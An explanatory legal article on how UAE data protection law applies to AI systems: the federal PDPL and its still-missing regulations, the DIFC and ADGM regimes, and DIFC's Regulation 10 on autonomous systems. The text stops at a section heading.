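# The UAE Personal Data Protection Law and the legal framework for AI in the UAE

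## Which law applies where in the UAE, and what existed before 2021

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven emirates, has no single statute on artificial intelligence. A company that runs an AI system there must mainly follow data protection law, which governs how organisations may collect, use and share information about people, along with criminal law and the rules of particular sectors. The country's first general data protection statute, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021 (PDPL), took effect on 2 January 2022. It borrows heavily from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024).

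The PDPL does not apply in two business districts, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), which have their own civil and commercial law, courts and data protection regulators. A company in the DIFC and another elsewhere in Dubai can therefore run the same chatbot on the same kind of customer records under different statutes.

### Federal law, emirate law and the forms they take

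*The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates* divides lawmaking between the federation and the emirates. Article 120 lists matters that only the federation legislates on and administers, including defence, currency, public health and telecommunications. Under Article 121, the federation also legislates on banking, insurance, labour relations, copyright, and the main penal, civil and commercial codes, but need not administer them. All other matters belong to the emirates. Article 149 also lets the emirates make rules on Article 121 matters, but under Article 151 an emirate rule is void to the extent that it conflicts with federal law.

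Data protection and AI are on neither list. The federation's power to pass a data statute presumably comes from its authority over the civil and commercial codes and over communications. Dubai has its own Data Law, which according to Baker McKenzie mandates the sharing and reuse of data relating to the emirate.

The Cabinet drafts an ordinary federal law and sends it to the forty-member Federal National Council. The draft then goes through the President to the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. Ratification takes five votes, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The Federal National Council may amend or reject a draft, but the President may still issue the law once the Supreme Council has ratified it.

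The PDPL is a decree-law. Article 113 of the Constitution allows the President and the Cabinet to issue a decree-law when the Supreme Council, made up of the emirates' rulers, is in recess and the matter is urgent. The rulers must receive it within a week, and it loses its force if they refuse approval. If they approve it, it has the same rank as any other statute. The Federal National Council is notified of a decree-law but does not debate it before it is issued.

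A Cabinet resolution ranks below a federal law and is binding only within the limits of the law it implements. Article 60 allows the Cabinet to issue the regulations needed to implement a federal law, as long as they do not amend the law, suspend it or exempt anyone from it. The Executive Regulations that the PDPL calls for belong at this level.

Guidelines are not part of this constitutional scheme. Ministries and regulators publish them, and ignoring one is not in itself an offence unless a binding rule or licence condition incorporates it. A guideline can still matter in a dispute. In the UAE chapter of Lex Mundi's *Global Data Privacy Guide* (2022), the law firm Afridi & Angell expected a court to judge a company after a data breach by the best practice of its industry. A well-known guideline would be natural evidence of that practice.

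### How the financial free zones got their own law

"Mainland" usually means the UAE outside its free zones. A free zone is an area with its own authority for registering and licensing companies, and the country has many. According to Lex Mundi's guide, companies in most free zones must follow the zone's own rules but remain subject to most federal and emirate law. For example, Dubai Healthcare City, a medical free zone, has had its own regulation on patient information since 2013 but does not have a separate law of contract.

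DIFC and ADGM are different because they are financial free zones. Without a constitutional change, the federal codes would have overridden a Dubai statute that set up a separate commercial law for one district. The federation therefore amended Article 121 of the constitution on 10 January 2004. *Constitutional Amendment No (1) of 2003* (2004) added financial free zones to the list of federal legislative powers, including the power to set "the boundaries within which they are exempted" from federal rules.

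The exemption came two months later, in *Federal Law No. (8) of 2004 on Financial Free Zones* (2004). Article 3 subjects the zones and their financial activities to all federal laws except civil and commercial ones. A federal decree establishes each zone, and the Cabinet sets its location and area. Article 7 allows the emirate concerned to issue the legislation the zone needs for its work. DIFC Law No. 3 of 2004, which covers civil and commercial matters, cites Article 3 as the reason DIFC law can apply in the DIFC despite federal law on the same subjects (DIFC, 2004).

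Federal criminal laws, including those on money laundering, still apply in the zones. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates finance in DIFC, confirms this in *Laws and Rules*. An employee in DIFC who breaks into a database is therefore subject to the same cybercrime law as one in Sharjah.

The 2004 law does not define "civil and commercial", which could have left it unclear whether a federal data protection statute applied in the zones. Such a statute creates private rights, but it also sets up a regulator with powers to penalise, which looks more like administrative law. If it counted as administrative law, it would apply in the zones by default. The PDPL avoids the question by excluding companies in free zones that have their own data laws.

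| | Mainland | Ordinary free zone | Financial free zone (DIFC, ADGM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and commercial law | Federal | Mostly federal, plus the zone's own rules | The zone's own |
| Criminal law | Federal | Federal | Federal |
| General data protection law | PDPL | PDPL, unless the zone has its own data law | The zone's own |

The exemption for financial free zones covers many companies that are not financial firms. The 2004 law counts consultancy and the supply of goods and services inside a zone as ancillary activities, so a zone can house many businesses besides banks. DIFC had about 10,000 active companies in mid-2026, according to 24.ae's *الإمارات تدمج المناطق الحرة والبر الرئيسي.. الرهان على مراكز الخزينة والتكنولوجيا المالية*. Only 1,134 of them were regulated financial firms, while 1,933 belonged to what the centre counts as its AI, fintech and innovation community. The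 PDPL therefore does not cover a good part of the country's AI business.

### The decree-law of November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the government announced a new federal decree-law on financial free zones. The state news agency's text, published in Al Bayan as *حكومة الإمارات تصدر مرسوماً بقانون اتحادي في شأن المناطق الحرة المالية* (2026), shows that the zones remain exempt from federal civil and commercial law, now with two qualifications. Federal provisions that expressly extend to the financial free zones apply there, and a zone may adopt particular federal civil or commercial provisions through its own legislation. The federation can therefore apply a future data or AI statute to DIFC and ADGM by expressly extending it to them.

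The larger practical change concerns the mainland. The 2004 law confined a zone company's physical presence to the zone and barred zone banks from taking mainland deposits or dealing in dirhams, the national currency. The Cabinet could permit work elsewhere in the country, but only during a zone's first four years. *Cabinet Resolution No. (28) of 2007* (2007) let zone companies set up branches or subsidiaries on the mainland, which was a more durable route. Varghese reported in *UAE issues financial free zone law to expand mainland access* that the new decree-law lets them do business on the mainland without premises there, subject to rules that the relevant authorities will set. Fintech companies in the zones may also settle clients' transactions in dirhams through segregated accounts at mainland banks.

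The agency's text does not give the decree-law's number or start date, or specify whether it repeals or amends the 2004 law. Repeal seems more likely because the decree-law covers the same ground, from the scope of federal law to dealings in dirhams, but this is an inference. Under the constitution, a federal law takes effect by default one month after publication in the Official Gazette, unless it sets another date. If that default applies here, a decree-law published around the day of its announcement would not take effect before the end of December 2026.

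It is also unsettled which data law applies when a zone company does business on the mainland. For example, a DIFC wealth adviser with no office outside the zone might use an AI assistant to advise a customer who lives in Sharjah. Article 3 of the 2007 resolution suggests that the PDPL applies, because it subjects zone companies that practise their activities elsewhere in the country to all federal laws, including civil and commercial ones. The PDPL also covers the processing of UAE residents' data, which includes this customer's.

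The argument for DIFC law alone looks somewhat stronger. The PDPL's exclusion depends on the company, not the customer's address. A Cabinet resolution cannot amend a statute, and even if the resolution makes the PDPL apply, the exclusion applies with it. The old route of using a mainland subsidiary raised less of a problem, because the subsidiary is a mainland company and falls under the PDPL. The authorities could change the answer by making compliance with federal data rules a condition of working without premises. Until their conditions appear, a zone company with mainland customers has reason to plan for both regimes.

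### Privacy law before 2021

The PDPL and the zone laws share terms with the GDPR that older UAE law mostly lacked. Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified from it, alone or combined with other information, such as a name, a voice recording or a record of someone's movements. The controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. If a clinic pays a software company to transcribe consultations, the clinic is the controller and the software company is the processor. If the software company also trains a model on the recordings for its own purposes, it would normally become a controller for that use. Automated processing means processing by a program that runs with no human involvement or only limited human supervision. A system that ranks job applicants is still automated if a recruiter barely reviews the list.

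Before 2021, mainland law protected secrets more than it regulated data. Article 31 of the constitution guarantees the confidentiality of post, telegraph and other communications, and Article 36 protects the home from entry without permission. Both leave the detail to ordinary law, and much of it was criminal law. The Penal Code of 1987 punished people who disclosed secrets entrusted to them, and a cybercrime law of 2012 added offences committed through computers and networks. The federation replaced both laws in 2021, in the same round of legislation that produced the PDPL.

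Some sectors had more detailed rules. Under the credit information law of 2010, a company needed a person's consent to use or disclose their credit information, with some exceptions. The consumer protection law of 2020 barred suppliers from using customers' data for marketing, according to the UAE Government's overview of data legislation.

The most developed of these texts was Federal Law No. 2 of 2019 on information technology in health care. Lex Mundi's guide lists its main duties as keeping health data confidential, protecting it from unauthorised alteration, and retaining it for 25 years after a patient's last procedure. Anyone who wanted to use patient information for something other than health care needed the patient's written approval, except in listed cases such as scientific and clinical research. That exception matters to AI developers because whether their work counts as research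 or product development may decide whether they can use hospital records at all. The UAE Government describes the law as covering the free zones too, so it may be one of the federal provisions that the November 2026 decree-law carries into DIFC and ADGM, if the health law's reference to free zones is express enough.

Before 2021, general data protection law in the GDPR's sense existed only in the free zones. DIFC passed its first data protection law in 2004 and replaced it in 2007 and again in 2020. ADGM issued its first regulations in 2015 and new ones in 2021. Dubai Healthcare City's 2013 regulation covered only patients' information and the organisations that held it.

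On the mainland, outside the regulated sectors, Afridi & Angell found no rules of general application on storing, securing or retaining personal data. Lawyers reasoned that if the law forbade disclosing a secret, a company presumably had to take reasonable steps to stop it leaking. The firm acknowledged that this reasoning rested on assumptions about how a UAE court would view a breach, and that nobody could state precisely which measures a company had to take. The reasoning also covered only disclosure, so it offered little to a person whose data a company kept safe but used in ways the person never expected. For example, an employer that scored job applicants with software broke no general data protection rule as long as it kept the records to itself, and a rejected applicant had no federal data regulator to complain to.

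## The 2021 federal Personal Data Protection Law and its missing regulations

On paper, the PDPL gave that rejected applicant rights and a regulator. The President issued it on 20 September 2021, along with a second decree-law creating the Data Office. The PDPL's 31 articles don't mention artificial intelligence, but they apply to it through broad definitions. "Processing" covers almost anything a computer can do with personal data, and "profiling" means automated processing that assesses traits such as a person's finances, health, behaviour or reliability. The official English translation, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), is clumsy in places, and the Arabic text prevails over it.

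### Who the law covers

Article 2 applies the PDPL to controllers and processors in the UAE, wherever the people whose data they process live. It also covers companies abroad that process the data of people inside the UAE. The GDPR is narrower, applying to a company with no EU establishment only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Alkhaja, Jayousi and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Business In... 2026*, say the PDPL has a similar test, but Article 2 does not contain one. As worded, the law covers a Californian developer that trains a model on posts by people in Dubai, even if it sells nothing there, though the UAE may be unable to make that developer comply.

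The law does not apply to government data, to government bodies that process personal data, or to personal data held by security and judicial authorities. It therefore does not cover a police force's face recognition system. It probably does cover state-owned companies, because its definition of an establishment includes companies wholly owned by the federal or local government. A state-owned AI company that trains on customer records should therefore assume that the PDPL applies, unless the records are government data, a term the law does not define. By contrast, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021) counts any company with at least 25% government capital as a government entity.

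The PDPL excludes health, banking and credit data only to the extent that separate legislation covers them, as Baker McKenzie's *Key Data and Cybersecurity Laws* (2025) notes. A hospital's patient files come under the 2019 health law. If an employer's software infers depression from a worker's typing, that inference is also health data, and the PDPL applies if the health law does not cover it. Article 2 also excludes companies in free zones that have their own data laws.

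### Consent and the training of models

Article 4 prohibits processing personal data without the person's consent, with some exceptions. For example, a company may process data when necessary to perform a contract with the person, meet an obligation under another UAE law, protect the public interest, or carry out scientific and statistical studies. Consent must be specific, clear and unambiguous, and the person may withdraw it at any time. The law sets no age at which children can consent to data processing. A separate 2025 law addresses children's online safety.

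The list has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. That ground matters to AI developers in Europe. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026), the EU's data protection board published draft guidelines in July 2026 on scraping the web to train generative AI. The guidelines explain how a developer relying on this ground should weigh the interests involved, and suggest safeguards such as leaving out certain sources.

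A mainland developer cannot rely on legitimate interests. The law firm Bizilance lists them among the federal grounds in Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), but Article 4 does not include them. The article does allow the Executive Regulations to add exceptions, and BSA Law's *Data Protection in the UAE* (2024) called the possible addition of legitimate interests one of the most anticipated points of those regulations.

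For a developer that scrapes the web, the most useful exception covers data that has "become available and known to all by an act of the Data Subject". Details that people post about themselves on a public blog fit. A photograph uploaded by a friend, a newspaper's account of a lawsuit and a leaked customer list do not obviously fit, because the person concerned did not make them public. A crawler collects all of these and cannot easily tell which ones the exception covers.

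The exception also removes only the need for consent. Under Article 5, the developer must still process the data fairly and transparently, limit it to what the purpose requires, and keep it accurate. Article 13 also requires the controller to tell each person, before processing starts, why it will process their data and with whom it will share it. A developer that scrapes millions of pages cannot notify each person individually. The GDPR has an exception for disproportionate effort when a company gets data from a source other than the person, but the PDPL does not.

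The main difficulty with customer records is that Article 5 allows a company to use them for a new purpose only if it is compatible with the purpose for which they were collected. A "similar or close" purpose counts as compatible. An online shop that keeps chat logs to handle complaints could argue that training its complaints chatbot on them is close enough, but selling them to a company that builds a general-purpose model is not. Training the chatbot also needs a legal ground under Article 4, and the shop would find it hard to argue that training is necessary to perform its contract with the customer who complained. Consent would be the safest ground.

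If a customer later withdraws that consent, the earlier training remains lawful, but Article 15 lets the customer demand that the shop erase the data it holds. The law does not address whether this right extends to a model that has memorised part of a chat.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by anonymising the data first, which requires making it impossible to identify the person in any way. If they replace names with codes but keep the key, the data is only pseudonymised and remains personal. The exception for scientific and statistical studies might also help, but the law does not define a study, so it is unclear whether product development qualifies.

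Article 21 requires an impact assessment before a controller uses a modern technology that poses a high risk to privacy. An assessment is mandatory for processing a large volume of sensitive data, which includes anything that reveals a person's health, ethnic origin, religious beliefs or family. The same applies to systematic automated evaluations of people that have legal consequences or a serious impact on them. The controller must describe the processing, evaluate its necessity and risks, and propose ways to reduce those risks. It must then review the results regularly. Article 21 does not require the controller to publish the assessment or send it to the Data Office, so the people it concerns may never see it.

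### Transfers abroad

A mainland company that sends personal data to a model hosted in another country is making a cross-border transfer. Article 22 allows transfers to places the Data Office has approved, either because they have adequate data protection laws or because the UAE has an agreement with them. BSA Law noted in 2024 that the office had not published a list of approved countries.

Without an approval, the company must rely on Article 23. It allows transfers with the person's explicit consent, or where they are necessary for a contract with the person, for legal claims, for international judicial cooperation or for the public interest. It also allows transfers under a contract that binds the recipient to the PDPL's standards but, read literally, only if the recipient is in a country with no data protection laws. On that reading, a company that uses a data centre in Ireland can't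 use the contract route, because Ireland has such laws, and it has no published approval to rely on either. BSA Law's lawyers write in Chambers and Partners that many businesses use contracts modelled on the GDPR anyway.

The same lawyers describe transfers from the mainland to DIFC or ADGM as cross-border. This seems inconsistent with the PDPL, because Articles 22 and 23 concern data leaving "the State", defined as the United Arab Emirates, and both zones are inside it. The zones' own laws govern transfers from the zones to the mainland.

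### Automated decisions under Article 18

The PDPL's most direct rule on AI is Article 18, which covers decisions that result from automated processing. It resembles Article 22 of the GDPR but differs in almost every detail.

| | PDPL, Article 18 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any that result from automated processing, even with limited human supervision | Those based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects |
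| Basic right | To object | Not to be subject to the decision |
| Contract exception | The contract provides for automated processing | The decision is necessary for the contract |
| Exception for other laws | Another UAE law requires the processing | EU or national law authorises the decision and sets safeguards |
| Consent exception | Prior consent | Explicit consent |
| Human involvement | Review on request | In contract and consent cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |

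The UAE right covers more decisions, and a company cannot avoid it by having an employee briefly review the output. But the right is weaker once it applies. Article 18 lets people object to a decision but does not oblige the company to suspend it, change it or give reasons. Article 17, by contrast, lets people object to direct marketing and stop it.

The PDPL's exceptions are also easier to meet. A lender that relies on the GDPR's contract exception must show that it needs the automated decision to enter into or perform the contract, while under the PDPL a clause in the contract appears to be enough.

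The law is less clear about whether someone who falls under an exception can still ask for human review. In the English text on UAE Legislation, paragraph 2 removes the right to object in the three excepted cases, and paragraph 4 requires the controller, on request, to "include the human element" in reviewing automated decisions. A company could argue that paragraph 4 applies only after a valid objection, so people in the excepted cases have no right to a review.

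The better reading is that the right to human review still applies in the excepted cases. Paragraph 4 refers to automated decisions in general and does not mention an objection. Paragraph 2 overrides only paragraph 1, and paragraph 3 tells controllers not to prejudice people's rights in the excepted cases. This reading would also bring the law closer to the GDPR, where human intervention is a safeguard for people who agreed to the automated decision by contract or consent. The right is still limited, because Article 18 does not specify how soon the review must happen, who must carry it out or whether that person must have the power to reverse the result.

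### Example: an employer that screens applicants with AI

Suppose a retailer in Sharjah receives 5,000 applications for 50 jobs. A software company's AI tool scores each applicant's CV and short video interview, and automatically rejects everyone below a set score. The retailer is the controller and the software company is its processor. The PDPL also covers applicants living abroad, because the retailer is in the UAE.

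The retailer's main duties are as follows:

- Under Article 4, it needs consent or an exception. It could argue that the applicants asked it to take steps towards an employment contract, but it would have to show that AI scoring was necessary for this. Consent is safer.
- Under Article 13, it must tell applicants beforehand why it is processing their data, with whom it will share the data and how it will protect any data sent abroad.
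- Under Article 21, it must carry out an impact assessment, assuming that losing the chance of a job counts as a serious impact.
- Under Article 10, it probably needs a data protection officer, who checks compliance and handles complaints. This is mandatory for systematic and comprehensive assessments of sensitive data, and CVs and videos often reveal ethnic origin or family.
- Under Articles 5 and 7, it must limit the data to what it needs, delete or anonymise it once the purpose has ended, keep a record of the processing and choose a processor with sufficient safeguards.

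Article 13 does not require the retailer to volunteer that it uses automated decisions, though the general duty of transparency in Article 5 is a good argument for telling applicants anyway. Applicants can get this information for free if they ask. Even then, Article 13 entitles them to the decisions made by automated processing, but does not mention the reasoning or the scoring criteria.

A rejected applicant can ask for this information, correct errors in the data, object to the decision and request human review. But the retailer can block the objection by putting a consent box on the application form. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which is doubtful when an applicant must tick a box to be considered. The PDPL's definition of consent has no such requirement. If the consent is valid, the applicant loses the right to object and must rely on human review, so it matters whether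 the right to review still applies under the exceptions.

The software company may use the CVs only on the retailer's instructions. It would need its own legal ground under Article 4 to train its next model on them for its own benefit. An applicant who suspects a violation by either company may complain to the Data Office under Article 24.

### The missing regulator, regulations and penalties

The Data Office is meant to investigate such a complaint. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) attached the office to the Cabinet and gave it its own legal personality and budget. It also empowered the office to propose data protection policies and legislation, issue guidance, receive complaints and investigate compliance. The telecommunications regulator was to provide administrative support for the first two years.

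The UAE Data Office never became fully operational, and a new federal authority is absorbing it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Lawyers at BSA Law report that, in practice, the telecommunications regulator has answered data protection inquiries.

The Cabinet has also not issued the regulations, which Article 28 required within six months of the law's promulgation, or by about 20 March 2022. BSA Law counted more than 20 references to them in the law. Without them, nobody knows which small-scale processors the Data Office may exempt, which technologies and data volumes make a data protection officer mandatory, or what extra conditions apply to transfers abroad.

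Article 9 requires a controller to notify the Data Office when it becomes aware of a breach that would harm people's privacy, but it also leaves the reporting period to the regulations. There is therefore no fixed deadline like the GDPR's 72 hours. Bizilance describes the federal duty as immediate, which is a fair reading of "at the time it becomes aware".

According to Eduverse's guide for education technology companies, *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*, a search of the official portal in Arabic on 20 September 2026 found no Executive Regulations for the PDPL. The portal carries other regulations from 2026, such as UAE Legislation's *Cabinet Resolution of 2026 Promulgating the Executive Regulations of Federal Decree-Law* (2026), on "know your customer" reports. Web and news searches in early December 2026 also found no sign that the Cabinet had issued the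 PDPL's regulations.

Reports that the PDPL's regulations have been issued may be about Egypt's data protection law, which has the same initials. CMS's *Egypt's PDPL* covers the regulations Egypt issued under a 2025 ministerial decision.

Published figures for fines also need checking, because Article 26 of the PDPL leaves it to the Cabinet to decide which acts are violations and what the administrative penalties are. Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024) accordingly lists no penalties under the law. ConsentStack's *UAE PDPL*, a software vendor's page, gives administrative penalties of up to AED 5 million per violation and up to a year in prison, but neither figure is in the PDPL, and the page itself notes that the regulations are still pending.

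The regulations for the UAE's 2023 competition law were also long delayed. Like the PDPL regulations, they were expected within six months, but they appeared only in April 2026, as White & Case's *UAE issues long-anticipated executive regulations for its Competition Law* (2026) reports. The PDPL regulations are now more than four and a half years late.

### Whether the duties bind now

Eduverse considers the duties in Articles 5 to 23 of the PDPL to be in force already, and BSA Law's lawyers call companies' obligations "already binding", partly because cybercrime, health and telecommunications laws impose similar ones. But Chambers and Partners' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) describes the PDPL as in force but not yet enforced, and CMS's *Introduction* to the 2021 reforms told businesses that enforcement would start six months after the regulations.

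Both descriptions can be true, since a duty can exist before anyone can punish a breach of it. Article 29 is harder to interpret. It gives controllers and processors six months from the issue of the regulations to comply, and the Cabinet may extend this once by another six months. If the article means that companies may lawfully fail to comply until this period ends, much of the PDPL does not fully bind them yet. If it only protects them from penalties while they adapt, the duties have applied since 2 January 2022.

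The wording of Article 29 favours companies, because a compliance period has little point if every duty already applies in full. But if no duty applied until the period ended, the law's start date would have little effect. The most defensible reading is probably that people already have their rights under the law, but a company has a strong defence against sanctions until the deadline passes.

The difference could matter in a criminal case. Article 13 of the cybercrime law punishes anyone who uses information technology to process the personal data of UAE nationals or residents "in violation of the legislation in force". The penalty is detention, a fine of AED 50,000 to AED 500,000, or both, as the Public Prosecution reminded the public in January 2022 (Gulf Today, *Up to Dhs500000 fine detention for illegally collecting personal information on Emiratis*, 2022). If the PDPL counts as legislation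 in force, the Sharjah retailer could commit a crime by scoring applicants without consent or an exception, even though the PDPL has no penalties yet. The retailer would reply that it still has time to comply. A prosecution would also be unusual, since in Baker McKenzie's experience most cases under the older privacy offences involved data theft by employees, financial crime or wider disputes between the parties.

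The rejected applicant could also sue under general civil law, but would probably have to prove harm, and it is hard to show that a human recruiter would have made an offer.

If the Cabinet issued the regulations at the end of December 2026, companies would have until the end of June 2027 to comply, or until the end of 2027 with an extension. Storage counts as processing under the PDPL, so a company that still held CVs or scraped posts at the deadline would need a legal ground for keeping them, even if it had collected them years earlier.

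## Data protection in DIFC and ADGM, and DIFC's rule on AI systems

DIFC and ADGM both have data protection laws in full force, even though the mainland's regulations have not been issued. Each zone has a Commissioner of Data Protection who can investigate complaints and fine companies. DIFC also has a binding rule, Regulation 10, on AI systems that process personal data.

### The two zones' laws

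DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020) took effect on 1 July 2020. ADGM's board of directors enacted the Data Protection Regulations 2021, which are the zone's main data protection statute despite their name.

Both laws follow the GDPR more closely than the PDPL does. Unlike the PDPL, they accept legitimate interests as a ground for processing. A DIFC bank could therefore argue that it may train a fraud detector on customers' transactions without asking for each customer's consent. In DIFC, processing sensitive data requires a second ground from Article 11 of the law, such as explicit consent or the person having made the data public.

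| | DIFC | ADGM |
|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds | Consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, functions of DIFC bodies, legitimate interests | The same in substance, with ADGM's public bodies in place of DIFC's |
| Solely automated decisions with serious effects | Right to object and to require a manual review, with exceptions | Right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions |
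| Reporting a breach to the Commissioner | Without undue delay, with no fixed number of hours | Within 72 hours where feasible |
| Maximum fine | USD 100,000 for a contravention listed in the law's schedule, with larger fines possible for serious cases | USD 28 million |

DIFC fines need not become public. The standard notice in DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) warns that the Commissioner may publish the details if the company does not object to the fine. A lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that the Commissioner is inactive.

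The same regulations list the places to which a DIFC company may send personal data without extra safeguards. The 2023 list includes ADGM, the EU countries it names and California, but not the UAE mainland or the United States as a whole. A DIFC company can therefore rely on the list to send personal data to a model hosted in California. If the model runs in Virginia or Sharjah, the company needs another basis for the transfer, such as the Commissioner's standard contractual clauses.

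ADGM has also put draft amendments to its law out for consultation. The draft *Data Protection Regulations (Amendment No. 1) 2025* (2025) starts with changes to section 7, on sensitive data.

### DIFC's 2025 amendments

DIFC amended its data protection law on 8 July 2025, effective 15 July, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Announces Enactment of Amendments to Select DIFC Legislation through DIFC Law*. The most important change lets people sue a company directly in the DIFC Courts. Previously, according to DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025), a person had to complain to the Commissioner first, and could seek compensation in court only if the Commissioner declined to act or took action the person disagreed with.

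According to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates*, the new right is in Article 64A and covers any damage that results from a breach of the law, including distress. If a chatbot reveals an employee's medical details to a colleague, the employee could therefore claim without having lost money, but would still have to prove the breach and the distress.

The amendments also rewrote Article 6, which defines the companies the law covers. A company incorporated in the DIFC must still comply wherever it processes data. A company incorporated elsewhere must comply if it processes data in the zone as part of "stable arrangements". The amendments removed the exemption for occasional processing.

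Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Hadef & Partners' *An Analysis of Adopted Amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* concludes that even a one-time contract may now bring an outside vendor under the law. It cites a 2024 DIFC court decision about Careem, a ride-hailing company that used pick-up and drop-off points in the zone, as a guide to how far the law extends. Baker McKenzie considers the legal position substantively unchanged.

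DIFC had also proposed a GDPR-style test that would have applied its law to companies offering goods or services to people in the zone or monitoring them, but dropped it. DIFC law therefore does not cover a Californian chatbot company merely because some of its users work in the zone. The PDPL might cover the company, because those users are in the UAE.

The old Article 6 defined processing "in the DIFC" by the physical location of the equipment or staff, but the new one doesn't define it. DLA Piper leaves open whether the Commissioner will now interpret the phrase more broadly. A broader interpretation could extend the law to an AI company outside DIFC whose servers are in Ireland but whose model handles details that people type in DIFC.

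The amendments also raised the maximum fine for skipping a required impact assessment from USD 20,000 to USD 50,000, and the maximum for breaking the rules on disclosing data to public authorities from USD 10,000 to USD 50,000.

### Which systems and companies Regulation 10 covers

Regulation 10 applies to a "System", meaning a machine-based system that operates with at least some autonomy, can process personal data and generates output from it. People or the system itself may set the purposes of the processing.

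DIFC's guidance notes, printed as footnotes to the text, exclude software that has no autonomy and that people control deterministically. The rule therefore covers a language model that ranks applicants, but not a filter that rejects every applicant without a driving licence. A conventional credit-scoring model is harder to classify because it always gives the same score for the same data, but it learned its weights from data on past borrowers.

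Under the notes, using a system that looks or behaves like an identifiable person also counts as processing that person's data, even if the resemblance is accidental and the system handles no other personal data. A company whose digital presenter happens to resemble a real newsreader would therefore have to comply with DIFC's data protection law.

The rule gives companies three roles:

- A Deployer is a person or company that has authority over the system, directs it or benefits from its operation or output.
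- A Provider develops a system, or has one developed, in order to make it available to others.
- An Operator is a Provider that also runs or supervises the system for a Deployer and on the Deployer's direction.

If a DIFC bank uses a chatbot that a software company built and runs for it, the bank is the Deployer and the software company is the Operator. Regulation 10 treats the bank as a controller and the software company as a processor. DIFC created these roles because an autonomous system may have nobody who fits the usual definition of a controller. The notes compare the system to an employee, whose employer is liable for the employee's actions.

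Under Regulation 10, a vendor that sells AI software and leaves the customer to run it is only a Provider. Most of the regulation's duties fall on Deployers and Operators, so the customer would have to get the necessary evidence from the vendor by contract. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* uses "Operator" more broadly than the regulation does, for any outside vendor that supplies an AI system.

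The definition of a Deployer is very broad. Read literally, it includes a customer who gets a useful answer from a bank's chatbot. The law exempts people acting for purely personal purposes, which covers most customers, but it does not exempt a company that receives an AI-written report from its consultant. DIFC probably did not mean to make that company responsible for the consultant's software.

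### Notices, evidence and the register

A company that uses personal data to train a system must follow the general principles in Article 9 of the DIFC law, including fairness, a specified purpose and data minimisation. Once people use the system through an application or website, Regulation 10.2.2 adds further duties.

The first is a notice when someone first uses the system. It must tell them about any processing that people do not start, control or direct. It must also describe:

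- the purposes that people have set for the processing
- the principles and limits within which the system can set further purposes
- the output and how the company uses it
- the principles behind the system's design, including its built-in safeguards
- the codes or certifications its developers followed, such as those of the OECD or the US standards institute NIST.

The notice must also explain how the system affects people's rights. DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024) connects this to an older, little-used duty in the 2020 law. Under that duty, if a technology prevents people from exercising their rights, the controller must tell them so and be satisfied that they understand the impact. For example, a company that cannot remove one customer's messages from a trained model should warn customers before it collects the messages. The PDPL has no comparable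 rule.

Under the notes, developers should "hard code" the principles that limit a system's self-defined purposes, so that the system cannot change them. This is difficult with a language model because its behaviour comes mostly from training. A developer can control which databases an AI agent may open, but cannot write an unbreakable rule about purposes into the model itself.

On request, the company must provide evidence that the system meets any certification requirements. It must also show the algorithms that make the system call in a human when processing may be unfair or discriminatory, when government authorities must have access to personal data, and when the system may break DIFC's rules on digital marketing and cookies. The company must include a risk assessment with the evidence for each situation.

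The company must also keep a register and provide it to "any relevant party" who asks. The regulation does not define that term, so it is unclear whether a journalist or a competitor would qualify. The register covers the system's uses, why they are necessary and proportionate, whether the system will be used solely for automated decisions, how people can access their data, and which third parties receive it. A company may redact the evidence to protect its intellectual property, but the Commissioner can demand the full version. The redaction clause does not mention the register.

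### Design principles and high-risk use

Regulation 10.3.1 requires any system that may affect people to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable by design. Some of these requirements are vague, such as the ethical principle that algorithmic decisions be "unbiased and mitigated". The transparency principle is more concrete, because the company must be able to explain the processing in non-technical terms and support the explanation with evidence.

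A separate provision bans the commercial use of any system that can process personal data for purposes outside limits set by people. The strictest provision, Regulation 10.3.3, bans commercial use for certain high-risk processing unless all of these conditions hold:

- The Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for high-risk systems.
- The system complies with them.
- The system processes personal data solely for purposes that people have defined or approved.
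- The Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, whose skills, status and tasks resemble those of a data protection officer.

The official text puts "and" before the last condition, so a company must meet all of them. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) misquotes this as "or", which would let a company choose one.

Summaries also tend to overstate which systems need a certificate. The DIFC law defines four kinds of high-risk processing: using new technology that materially increases the risk to people, processing large amounts of data where the risk is likely to be high, extensive automated evaluation with legal or similar effects, and processing large amounts of sensitive data. *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026) lists all four as triggers for assessing the extra duties, but Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to the first. A system that profiles thousands of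 people therefore needs a certificate only if it also involves "new or different" technology or methods that materially increase the risk to their security or rights, or make those rights harder to exercise.

Many recent AI systems that are used to evaluate people probably meet this test. An old scoring model might not, and the regulation does not specify how long a technology counts as new.

### When the duties became enforceable

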